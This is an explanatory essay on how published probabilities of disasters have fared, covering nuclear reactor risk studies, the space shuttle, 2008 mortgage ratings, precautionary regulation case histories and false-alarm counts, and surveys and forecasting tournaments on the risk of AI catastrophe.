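
Disasters are too rare for the tests used in forecasting tournaments and in Cooke's studies, but engineers and financial analysts have sometimes published a probability for a disaster that later happened. Such an estimate can fail because someone set the probability of a known hazard too low, because the model of how things go wrong was mistaken, or because nobody had listed the outcome. Only an unlisted outcome counts as ignorance in Stirling's sense. People remember the low estimates that were followed by a disaster and forget the others, so famous cases can show how estimates fail but not how often.

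### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1957, analysts at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the US estimated that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. After polling experts, the Atomic Energy Commission put the probability of such an accident at around one in a million per reactor per year. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* quotes the commission's admission that no one "will ever know" the exact figure. According to a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over as regulator, some of the experts had refused to give a number because they thought the probability was unknowable and that naming a figure would suggest otherwise.

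In 1965 a contractor estimated the probability of a major reactor accident at between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ per year. At the lower figure, a reactor would run for an average of about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. The commission recognised that the numbers were useless and blamed the difficulty of estimating common-cause failures, in which one event disables several safety systems at once.

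The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), directed by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was a much more serious attempt. US commercial reactors of this type had run for only about 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year) without a meltdown, so his team had no accidents to count. Instead, they broke accidents into steps. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a burst pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. A fault tree traces a system's failure back to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it. For example, if a pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years and emergency cooling fails after one burst in 100, the core melts this way once in 100,000 reactor-years.

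The team added up the probabilities of all the routes they had found and estimated the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. They thought this could be wrong by a factor of 5 either way, giving a range of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000. They admitted that nobody could prove the list of accidents complete, but considered it "unlikely" that they had missed one that would significantly change the total. In effect, they gave the catch-all hypothesis a small probability and left it out of the sum.

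### The Lewis review

The NRC then asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) couldn't say whether the estimate was too high or too low, but they were certain that its error bounds were too narrow. Rasmussen's team had probably been too optimistic about common-cause failures, and too pessimistic in giving operators no credit for improvising during an accident. In The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed with an interviewer that the findings might be right but that nobody could measure whether they were.

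The reviewers' best example concerns control rods, which shut a reactor down. The team put the chance that a single rod fails at 1 in 10,000. If rods fail independently, the chance that three neighbouring rods all fail is 10⁻¹². If one failure in 100 affects all three, it is 10⁻⁶. The team combined these two figures by multiplying them and taking the square root, which gave 10⁻⁹. Lewis and his colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". An ordinary average would have given about 5 × 10⁻⁷, 500 times as much.

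Still, Lewis and colleagues defended subjective probabilities and wanted regulators to use probabilities more. They pointed out that racetrack odds are only opinions, yet match the results remarkably well over time. They trusted engineers' judgment about familiar equipment but warned of major errors where nobody had any experience, as with the rupture of a reactor's steel pressure vessel. Where data were very thin, they preferred bounds to a single number, which is close to the case for credal sets.

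A more favorable review, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* by the consulting firm Science Applications, Inc., concluded that the mean risk estimate from Rasmussen's team was most likely 12 times too high and that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13. The reviewers therefore disagreed about the size of the risk but agreed that the team had been overconfident.

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. Two months later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

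### Three Mile Island and the record since

The accident began when pumps failed and a relief valve then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. The instruments wrongly showed the valve as closed, and the operators turned off pumps that they needed. Before 1975, safety experts had worried mainly about large pipes bursting. Rasmussen's team had concluded that small leaks and human errors mattered more, and the Lewis group had complained in 1978 that the NRC's priorities didn't reflect this. The risk analysts deserve a good deal of credit. They had listed the outcome, but according to the NRC history, they had not identified a sequence in which operators misread an instrument and turned off the pumps.

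US reactors had by then run for about 400 reactor-years. At a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one core melt in that time was about 2%, and at the upper bound of 1 in 4,000 it was nearly 10%. *Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400* (WASH-1400 was the Reactor Safety Study's report number) judged the accident consistent with the study's probability for a release of that kind. A single accident gives some reason to raise the estimate, but it is limited evidence about the true rate.

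Chernobyl followed in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. How badly the 1975 estimate did depends on which accidents one counts:

| Core melts counted | Reactor-years worldwide | Observed rate | Compared with 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island and Chernobyl | First 4,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 10 times as high |
| Those two and Fukushima, counted as one accident | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 times as high |
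| Those two and Fukushima's three reactors | 15,000 | 1 in 3,000 | Nearly 7 times as high |
| Fukushima only, counted as one accident | 15,000 | 1 in 15,000 | 1.3 times as high |

Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, conclude that the true risk in 1975 was 4 to 10 times the calculated risk. The factor of 10 is probably too high, because it comes from a period that includes two accidents but not the quieter decades that followed. The factor of 4 lies just inside the error bounds that Lewis's group considered too narrow. The comparison is also rough because the 1975 study covered American water-cooled reactors, and Chernobyl had a very different Soviet design.

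The last row of the table follows Benjamin and colleagues, who count only Fukushima as the result of a known risk. The 1975 calculation had left out the poor instruments at Three Mile Island, and the operators' actions at Chernobyl were beyond the scope of any risk analysis of the time. On this reading, Rasmussen's team was about right on the accidents it had modelled, and the excess came from those it hadn't. That would support those who stress ignorance, but it rests on only three accidents, classified after they happened. Benjamin and colleagues admit that some people would say Fukushima's risk had been underappreciated too.

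Later assessments have typically put the chance of a core melt between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, compare these figures with what happened. Even at 1 in 10,000, the expected number of core melts in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years is only 1 to 1.5. Three or more would occur by chance 8% to 19% of the time, so the observed count of at least three is not very surprising on its own. Large releases of radioactivity are harder to explain. The models implied about 0.1 of them, but there have been at least two, which would happen by chance no more than about 1% of the time. Sornette and his colleagues warn against drawing broad conclusions from such small numbers.

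Fukushima shows one likely reason for the gap. The standard models treated each reactor as a single unit in normal surroundings, but one tsunami knocked out the emergency power and led to three core melts. Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021), in *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?*, argue that the usual calculations can't account for links between the events that start accidents and the systems that protect against them, so they come out too low. The main fault was in the model, not in a failure to imagine such an accident. Rasmussen's team had already identified the loss of all electrical power as an important route to a meltdown, though the NRC took until 1988 to issue a rule on it.

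The models did even worse on how much damage accidents would cause. Using a list of 99 costly incidents and accidents, Sornette and colleagues found that events costing over a billion dollars were about 100 times more frequent than the curves from the 1970s implied. In their data, a tenfold increase in cost makes an event only about five times rarer. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, calculate that Fukushima alone caused nearly 60% of the damage from all 174 accidents in a larger database. In 2010, the year before Fukushima, a regulator's estimate of the average cost of an accident would have been far too low, however carefully she counted past accidents. But these lists include many kinds of nuclear facility, so the factor of 100 is only a rough guide for power reactors.

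Analysts did learn from events. In 1982 the NRC published a review of 19,400 incident reports from 1969 to 1979, which identified 52 events that were significant steps towards a possible meltdown, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*. Later assessments covered fires, earthquakes and reactors running below full power. In its 1990 assessment of five plants, the NRC reported types of failure that had been less well recognised in 1975, such as leaking pump seals, and advised caution about any calculated frequency below 1 in 100,000. Sornette and his colleagues found that the rate of incidents fell by roughly 70% after Chernobyl. The calculations therefore helped find weak points even when nobody could trust the total risk estimate.

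### The space shuttle

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. Feynman pointed out in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

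In 135 shuttle missions, NASA lost Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. If the managers' figure had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. If the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 was right, the chance was about 39%. Even someone who started out 99.9% sure of the managers' figure over the engineers' should now be more than 99% sure of the engineers'.

The managers hadn't derived their figure from past flights. A safety officer had examined the record and found that 121 of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rockets had failed, or about 1 in 25. He thought careful work might reduce this to just below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets carried no crew, and that the chance of success for a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0". They favoured "engineering judgment" over "numerical probability usage". The case is a good argument against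 trusting a number merely because an official can state one, as Elster warned, but not against using probability, because counting past failures would have brought the managers much closer to the truth.

The hazard was also known. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. In one case the erosion was a third as deep as the cut that had made a ring fail in a test, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the designers had never meant the rings to erode, so any erosion was a warning. Columbia was lost after a piece of insulating foam punctured its wing.

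Careful analysis would have come closer to the real risk but still underestimated it. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Teri Hamlin and her colleagues used NASA's final risk model to recalculate the risk of earlier flights, and put the first at 1 in 12. Benjamin and his colleagues estimate that just before Challenger's last flight, the real risk was about five times what a detailed assessment would have found at the time. In 1998, five years before Columbia was lost, an assessment of limited scope put the risk at 1 in 234. Precautions could also raise the risk unexpectedly. When NASA followed a directive to stop using Freon, a brand of CFC, to apply the foam, more debris hit the shuttle and the recalculated risk rose by about 80%.

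In *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, Cross and Vesely explain that new launchers fail more often than predicted because the models describe a mature vehicle whose early faults have been fixed. Benjamin and his colleagues found that the total risk of early flights was about 10 times the risk from known causes for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, and 3 times for the American Atlas. For Delta, whose designers had replaced the unreliable parts of an older rocket, the two risks were about equal.

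De Canson's defence of the catch-all needed this kind of record. An engineer assessing a hurriedly built new rocket could use it to multiply her calculated risk by between 3 and 10. But she would know that the outcome she was estimating was the loss of the rocket, and would be unsure only about its causes. The record is much less useful for estimating the risk of a harm that nobody can name.

### Mortgage securities in 2008

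Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks bundled mortgage debt into securities called collateralised debt obligations. Investors in the safest layer lost money only if many borrowers defaulted together. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), the forecaster Nate Silver reports that the rating agency Standard & Poor's gave the securities it rated highest a 0.12% chance of defaulting within five years. About 28% of them defaulted, more than 200 times the predicted rate.

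A small example shows how an error of this size can arise. Suppose a security contains ten loans, each with a 5% chance of default, and its safest layer loses money if at least five default. If the loans are independent, this happens about once in 16,000 cases. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance of a housing slump, and that each loan has a 32% chance of default in a slump and a 2% chance otherwise. Each loan still has a 5% chance of default overall, but the safest layer loses money about once in 54 cases. An analyst who knew each loan's overall chance of default but assumed the loans were independent would underestimate the risk to the safest layer by a factor of almost 300.

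Like the three control rods, the loans could all fail from a common cause, in this case falling house prices. Standard & Poor's had considered that possibility too. A simulation it published in 2005 found that a housing decline would cause defaults only among the lowest-rated mortgage securities. The ratings failed mostly because the model was wrong, though the agencies also had a motive for optimism, because the banks that issued the securities paid for the ratings.

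### Error bars in physics

Physicists have few such motives, and they measure the same quantities repeatedly. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986), Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared old measurements with later, better ones and found that physicists had consistently made their error bars too small. In 1941, for example, Raymond Birge recommended a value for the speed of light of 299,776 kilometres per second, plus or minus 4. The modern value is about 299,792, so he was off by about four times his stated error. Psychologists find the same overconfidence in laboratory experiments.

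The usual reason is that error bars cover the faults a physicist knows about but not those she hasn't noticed in her instruments or methods. She can still allow for unnoticed faults by looking up how far earlier measurements missed and widening her range to match, because the speed of light will be some number whatever went wrong. Similarly, a core melt or a lost shuttle is a definite outcome, even if its cause surprises everyone. In these cases, unlike that of the ozone layer, the Bayesian reply to Stirling works fairly well.

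### Adding the chance that the argument is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, proposed a general correction for very small calculated risks. A report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion really gives the chance if its argument is sound. The total risk also has to include the case in which the argument is flawed:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe, if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe, if flawed) × P(flawed)

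Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The first product is 0.000000001 × 0.999, or just under one in a billion. The second is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

The correction matters only when the calculated risk is tiny. The same chance of a flaw would hardly change a calculated risk of 10%, but it makes further precision pointless when the risk is very small. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that black holes made in the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would cause a disaster. With the same two figures for a flaw, the total risk would still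 be one in a million.

Ord and colleagues distinguish flaws in the calculation, the model and the underlying theory. A calculation flaw lost NASA a Mars spacecraft in 1999, when two pieces of software used different units. In 1954 the designers of a nuclear test predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. The flaw was in the theory when Lord Kelvin calculated in the nineteenth century that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew about radioactivity, which heats it from within. Only Kelvin's error came from a possibility no one had thought of, and checking his calculation would not have revealed it.

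### Where the two extra numbers come from

There is at least some evidence about the chance that an argument is flawed. Ord and his colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. They treat this as a lower limit, since many flawed papers are never retracted. But physicists may make fewer mistakes than medical researchers, and many flaws don't affect a paper's conclusion. One in 1,000 is therefore a reasonable guess for a careful argument, but nobody has measured how often risk assessments are flawed.

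The risk given a flaw is much harder to estimate, and Ord and his colleagues concede that "we really have very little idea" what it is for the collider. The total risk depends almost entirely on it, so the same report is consistent with very different totals. If the chance of a flaw stays at 1 in 1,000 and the risk given a flaw is 1 in 10, the total is 1 in 10,000. If the risk given a flaw is one in a million, the total is about two in a billion.

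A Bayesian can sensibly return to the probability she held before reading an argument if it turns out to be worthless, but a flaw rarely makes an argument worthless. An earlier safety report on another accelerator had relied on the Earth and Moon having survived natural collisions of the same kind. After the accelerator had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival was weaker evidence of safety than was assumed in the report. They corrected the flaw and concluded that the risk was below 10⁻¹² per year, lower than the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁹ in an earlier analysis.

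Lewis's group had written down a more general version of the formula in 1978, in which an analyst averages the results of several models, weighted by how likely each is to be right. They noted that the list of models must be complete, which is too hard to achieve in practice. Ord and his colleagues complete the list with a single catch-all hypothesis, "the argument is flawed". Their formula shows that leaving this hypothesis out is a mistake, but it doesn't show how to estimate what follows if the hypothesis is true.

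One objection is that the correction could justify banning everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and his colleagues answer that, without a plausible mechanism, not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. This answer works for pencils, but for a collider or a new solvent, someone has to judge whether a suggested mechanism is plausible enough to treat one risk as larger. Gardiner's "realistic" outcomes required the same judgment of probability.

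They also suggest relying on several independent arguments to reduce the risk from flaws. If three arguments for safety each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that all three are flawed is 1 in a billion. But if one flaw in 100 comes from a shared assumption that undermines all three, that chance rises to about 1 in 100,000. Multiplying the three small numbers without checking for shared assumptions repeats the mistake made with the control rods.

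## Regulatory case histories and counts of false alarms

Unlike a core melt or a lost shuttle, which engineers could name in advance, the harms that Stirling's case for precaution mostly relies on were ones nobody had named. The main collection of histories of such harms is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in two volumes (2001 and 2013).

### How the agency made the two volumes

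The first volume contains 14 case studies of hazards such as asbestos, CFCs, BSE and overfishing. The editors picked well-known hazards whose effects were understood well enough for governments' responses to be judged. They asked each author when the first credible scientific warning came, what regulators and others did about it, what this cost, and what lessons follow. Most of the authors had taken part in the events they described. Joe Farman, who wrote about CFCs and related gases, had discovered the ozone hole, and Michael Gilbertson had spent most of his career studying pollution in the Great Lakes and arguing for a clean-up. The agency disclosed the authors' involvement and expected them to be objective.

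The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) reports that outside experts reviewed its case studies. The editor chose the topics for this second volume with his team, an advisory board, and members of the agency's scientific committee and of the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of specialists in occupational and environmental health. David Gee of the agency counts 34 case studies across both volumes. Only five describe precautionary action, such as France's 1984 restrictions on tributyltin, a poison in ships' paint.

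The editors recommend long-term monitoring even where nobody suspects a particular harm, and keeping several competing technologies in use so that a surprise from one does less damage. They warn that research can reveal new areas of ignorance. In one Canadian study, a model of fish populations became less predictable as biologists added data. According to the second volume, most of the hazards turned out to cause more kinds of harm than people first thought, often at lower doses.

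### Warnings that people ignored

In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers and that its particles looked sharp and jagged under a microscope. By 1918 some American and Canadian insurers were wary of providing cover. Between 1898 and the 1920s, experts recommended studies of workers' deaths, but nobody set up systematic monitoring. Britain decided to ban white asbestos only in 1998, when past exposure was killing about 3,000 people there each year.

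Regulators could have put a probability on lung disease from asbestos, and insurers must have made some such judgment. Better probabilities would hardly have helped, because the people in charge didn't act on the evidence they had. Mesothelioma was different, because nobody had connected this cancer with asbestos until about 1960. But if regulators had reduced dust to prevent the lung disease they knew about, they would also have prevented many mesotheliomas.

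In a similar case, doctors gave pregnant women the synthetic oestrogen DES to prevent miscarriage, and years later it caused a rare vaginal cancer in some of their daughters. The European Environment Agency calls the cancer a complete surprise. But trial data from 1953 had already shown that the drug didn't work in certain groups of mothers and did them harm. That was enough to conclude that these women shouldn't take it, even without foreseeing the cancer.

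The agency says that in most of the 2001 cases, the relevant knowledge existed but never reached the people making the decisions. It also says there was more than enough evidence to act much earlier in all nine of the 2013 volume's histories of health hazards. An expected-utility calculation would probably have favoured acting in many of these cases, so they are good evidence that regulation was slow and sometimes obstructed, but weak evidence that probabilistic reasoning fails.

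Even the agency's examples of true ignorance can be disputed. It counts BSE as one, yet it also reports that American officials in the 1970s took seriously a possible link between human brain disease and scrapie, a sheep disease related to BSE. They kept infected animals out of the food chain, while British officials with the same evidence did not.

### CFCs as a test

CFCs are a better example. Thomas Midgley first made them in 1928 while looking for a non-toxic, non-flammable refrigerant, according to *Four before Forty* (2025), by the environmental campaign group EIA. Suppose an assessor in the 1930s had to decide whether to allow them. She could have assigned probabilities to fires, poisonings and leaks, and tests would have reassured her about the first two. She could also have assigned a high probability to the gas staying in the air for a long time, because it hardly reacts with anything.

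Scientists already knew that ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light, so she would have understood the claim that CFCs might destroy that ozone, and she could have given it a probability if asked. But nobody had a reason to ask until 1974, when Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed the mechanism. CFCs were safe in a kitchen because they are so stable, but that stability also lets them drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine that destroys ozone.

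She could still have assigned a vague prior probability to "some serious, lasting effect that nobody has listed". That prior would have counted against CFCs only if she had a reason to think them worse than other refrigerants, and their persistence was such a reason.

Even then, the prior probably wouldn't have justified a complete ban. Suppose CFC refrigerators are worth 10 units because they prevent fires and poisonings. Aerosol cans, which came later, are worth only 1 unit because they have easier substitutes. An unlisted harm would cost 1,000 units, and refrigerators are responsible for a quarter of the gas released and aerosols for the rest. If the damage is proportional to the amount of gas, then:

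- Refrigerators are worth allowing if the probability of harm is below 4%, because 0.04 × 250 = 10.
- Aerosols are worth forbidding if it is above about 0.13%, because 0.0013 × 750 is about 1.

If the probability of harm is between 0.13% and 4%, an assessor should allow CFCs in refrigerators and forbid them in aerosols. These figures are invented, and both limits would be ten times as high if the harm were 100 units instead of 1,000. But the range is wide enough that the assessor wouldn't need a precise probability. A vague prior could therefore have changed a decision about CFCs, though more plausibly for aerosols than for refrigerators. The United States did ban CFCs in aerosols first, in 1977, but by then scientists had identified ozone depletion as a possible harm.

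### Persistence as a warning sign

A Bayesian would count the persistence of CFCs as evidence for the catch-all hypothesis and then calculate as above. Stirling and his fellow editors would act on such warning signs as proxies for unknown harm, without assigning a probability. The European Environment Agency lists the persistence, wide dispersal and novelty of CFCs as warning signs. It also reports that Swedish chemicals policy already uses persistence and build-up in living things as proxies for unknown effects.

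In this case the two methods would have given similar advice. Stirling's has the advantage that the assessor needn't invent a number for the severity of a harm she can't describe. But she would still have to decide how many years of persistence are too many, and which benefits justify an exception. Novelty is little help as a criterion, because every new chemical is novel. The Bayesian calculation requires her to state these trade-offs, even if she has to guess the numbers.

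Neither method explains how someone in the 1930s would have known that persistence is a bad sign. People learned this largely from CFCs, PCBs and similar chemicals. Even when scientists could measure CFCs in the air, they didn't at first see the gases' persistence as a warning. According to The Conversation, before 1974 they thought the gases were harmless and used them to trace the movement of air between countries.

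Regulators have had that experience for decades. By 1975 scientists knew that CFCs were also powerful greenhouse gases, a second surprise from the same persistent chemicals. PFAS, a family of very persistent industrial chemicals, have since contaminated land and sea around the world. Legal Planet's *Everywhere and Forever All at Once* (2024) blames this partly on regulators who replaced precaution with risk assessment. That seems only partly right, since a risk assessor can also count persistence as evidence.

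The delay after 1974 had little to do with ignorance, because by then anyone could give a probability that CFCs were destroying ozone. A satellite programme detected major losses, but analysts set the readings aside as suspect. They had effectively treated so large a loss as close to impossible, which was a bad probability judgment about a named outcome, much like those of NASA's managers. Farman's team found the ozone hole in 1985 while doing work for another purpose.

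### The 88 alleged false alarms

Critics can fairly object that the editors chose these cases because harm followed. Someone who reads only about disasters will conclude that regulators should have acted sooner, whatever usually happens when they act early. The agency conceded in 2001 that all its cases were false negatives, hazards that governments had wrongly treated as harmless. It had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution. The representatives pointed to an American book with about 25, but after a closer look they didn't think even the best six were strong enough to submit.

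Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) tried to fill this gap in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts, and collected 88 alleged false alarms, most of them from a few books by critics of regulation. They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if authorities had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the risk did not exist. The phrase comes from the UN climate panel, which used it for a confidence of 67% to 95%. To judge the evidence, they consulted international scientific panels first, then national ones, then individual studies.

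Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the 2013 volume, list how they classified every case:

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Action against one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
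| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The list of real risks includes the destruction of the ozone layer, which a 1994 book had dismissed as exaggerated. Besides saccharin, the genuine false alarms were a 1976 campaign to vaccinate Americans against swine flu, restrictions on irradiated food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is no reason to avoid warranted precautions.

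The swine flu case also shows why acting on a false alarm need not be a bad decision. After an outbreak among soldiers at Fort Dix killed one of them, President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population. No epidemic came, and officials stopped the campaign after reports of a rare nerve disease among vaccinated people. But the flu pandemic of 1968 had cost the country $3.9 billion. Assuming the vaccine would have prevented a similar loss, the programme was financially worthwhile if the chance of a pandemic was above about 3.5%. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus reappeared, which might have been a better plan, though others thought distribution would then take too long.

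### Objections to the count

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed testing precaution this way but objected that the criteria label highly uncertain risks as real. For example, Hansen and colleagues treated deliberately pessimistic regulatory assumptions as true values and disputed statistical associations as known causes. Such criteria could classify even a nonexistent risk as real, which would explain why Hansen and colleagues found so few false alarms.

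The table contains some odd judgments that support him. It lists monosodium glutamate, a common flavouring, as a real risk, but lists BSE and the human disease it causes as undecided, even though the agency elsewhere treats them as an established disaster. Hansen and Tickner also claim that the Reactor Safety Study of nuclear power left out human error, but Rasmussen's team included it.

The standard of proof is an even larger problem, because a case needs strong evidence of safety to count as a false alarm, and such evidence is rare. Hansen and Tickner note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. The share of false alarms therefore depends heavily on the 32 undecided cases, which bring the total to 64 when added to the real risks and the false alarms. If all the undecided cases prove to be real risks, 4 of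 the 64 are false alarms, or about 6%. If all prove harmless, and regulators acted in every one, the figure is 36 of 64, or about 56%.

The definition also leaves out rules that are too strict for a small but real risk, although Hansen and colleagues mention that critics fear these too. The US National Academies point out that real regulatory problems seldom involve something that is simply harmful or harmless. The MMR scare doesn't count either, because no government restricted the vaccine, even though the scare led many British parents not to vaccinate their children.

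When a regulator keeps a useful product off the market, the people it would have helped usually never find out. In its first volume, the European Environment Agency argued that the costs of acting are easy to see, while the costs of failing to act are spread out and come later. That is true of what a company spends to obey a rule, but not of these lost benefits. Food irradiation is a partial exception because some analysts estimated what it could save. American regulators approved no new uses for almost twenty years, and one later estimate put the benefits at more than twice the costs. A product that nobody developed because they feared refusal wouldn't appear among the 88.

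Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, and say they set out their method so that others could repeat it. They remain confident that there were few genuine false alarms. On lost benefits, they reply that a full accounting must include the alternatives, such as better hygiene, which might have prevented the same food poisoning as irradiation. They add that all four false alarms led to useful research. These points are reasonable, but better hygiene was available with or without irradiation, and the research may have cost more than it was worth.

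The European Environment Agency adds that regulators can lift a mistaken precaution once research shows it was unnecessary, whereas some harms are permanent. This argument for waiting is strong for a chemical that lasts for centuries. It is weaker for restricting food irradiation or delaying a medicine, because any deaths that result are also permanent.

### The missing denominators

The agency's analysts describe how some asbestos workers mistakenly cited the healthy pensioners at their firm's Christmas party as evidence that the dust was harmless, overlooking those who had died. A collection of disasters is biased in the opposite direction, because it leaves out the products that turned out well.

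Suppose a book describes 20 persistent chemicals that did unexpected harm. If companies had introduced 100 persistent chemicals, the next one might have a 20% chance of doing such harm. If they had introduced 2,000, the chance might be 1%. The book would be the same in either case. An assessor would also need the rate for chemicals that break down quickly. If both rates were 1%, persistence wouldn't make unexpected harm more likely, although it would still make the harm last longer.

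The count of false alarms uses the wrong denominator for estimating how often precaution is needless. Four in 88 is roughly the share of published complaints about needless precaution that held up under this definition. A proper estimate would require checking how all the precautionary measures that governments adopted in some period turned out. Hansen and Tickner say that false alarms are rare compared with missed hazards, but nobody can calculate either rate from a list of complaints and a list of disasters.

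The single case of CFCs is enough to show that a serious harm can come from outside every list, so an assessor who gives the catch-all hypothesis a probability of zero is wrong. But the catch-all can still be given a probability. The agency's "virtual certainty" that assessors will miss something is itself a statement of probability, though it covers missing factors of any kind, which are far more common than harms as serious as the ozone hole. To estimate the chance of a serious surprise, regulators could follow every chemical licensed in a given year for several decades, including those that nobody complained about.

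## Surveys and tournaments that estimate AI catastrophe

Researchers often call a person's subjective probability of AI catastrophe "p(doom)". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for calculating it, and that "doom" can mean human extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) quotes figures of 0% from Yann LeCun, about 50% from Geoffrey Hinton and almost 100% from Eliezer Yudkowsky, all of whom have worked on AI for decades. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), an online panic broke out in September 2026 when millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely discuss such numbers. Surveys and tournaments are attempts to collect these estimates more systematically.

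### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Williams counts 169 participants, made up of 89 superforecasters (people with an excellent record on short-term questions) and 80 experts on AI or other global risks. They made forecasts alone, then explained them to teammates and tried to change each other's minds. Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 for decades, so the institute rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say.

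The AI question was whether AI would, by 2100, cause human extinction or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. The median estimate was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. A quarter of the AI experts gave estimates of 0.25% or less, and another quarter gave 12% or more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active and despite payments for being persuasive.

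There are reasons to distrust both medians. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that has long treated AI as a leading threat, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The wording of the questions may matter even more. In a parallel survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the institute asked for odds instead of a percentage and gave different examples. One of its employees thought this would affect tournament participants less, since they were more used to probabilities or had already considered the subject. That is plausible, but the effect on the public was so large that even a small fraction of it would matter.

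The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its results are now mainly of historical interest. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, a machine-written summary and so a weak source, says that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to AI advances that then happened, and experts 24.6%. Superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk may partly reflect their low expectations of AI progress. In a follow-up survey, their median estimate of that risk rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that AI able to replace all human labour would arrive by 2070.

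### Newer surveys and panels

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, about 15% of those they invited, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). They tested several wordings on randomly chosen groups. The first group gave a probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The second gave a probability that this would happen because people couldn't control AI systems. The third gave a probability that the first outcome would happen within the next 100 years.

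The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more probable. Yet its median estimate was 10%, compared with 5% for the first, and 51% of respondents gave it at least a 10% chance, compared with 47% for the first. Different people answered each question, so chance might explain the small gap between those shares. Still, the result resembles the marbles experiment, where naming a possibility seemed to raise the probability people gave it. Wording also changed the researchers' forecasts of AI progress. They gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation only by 2116.

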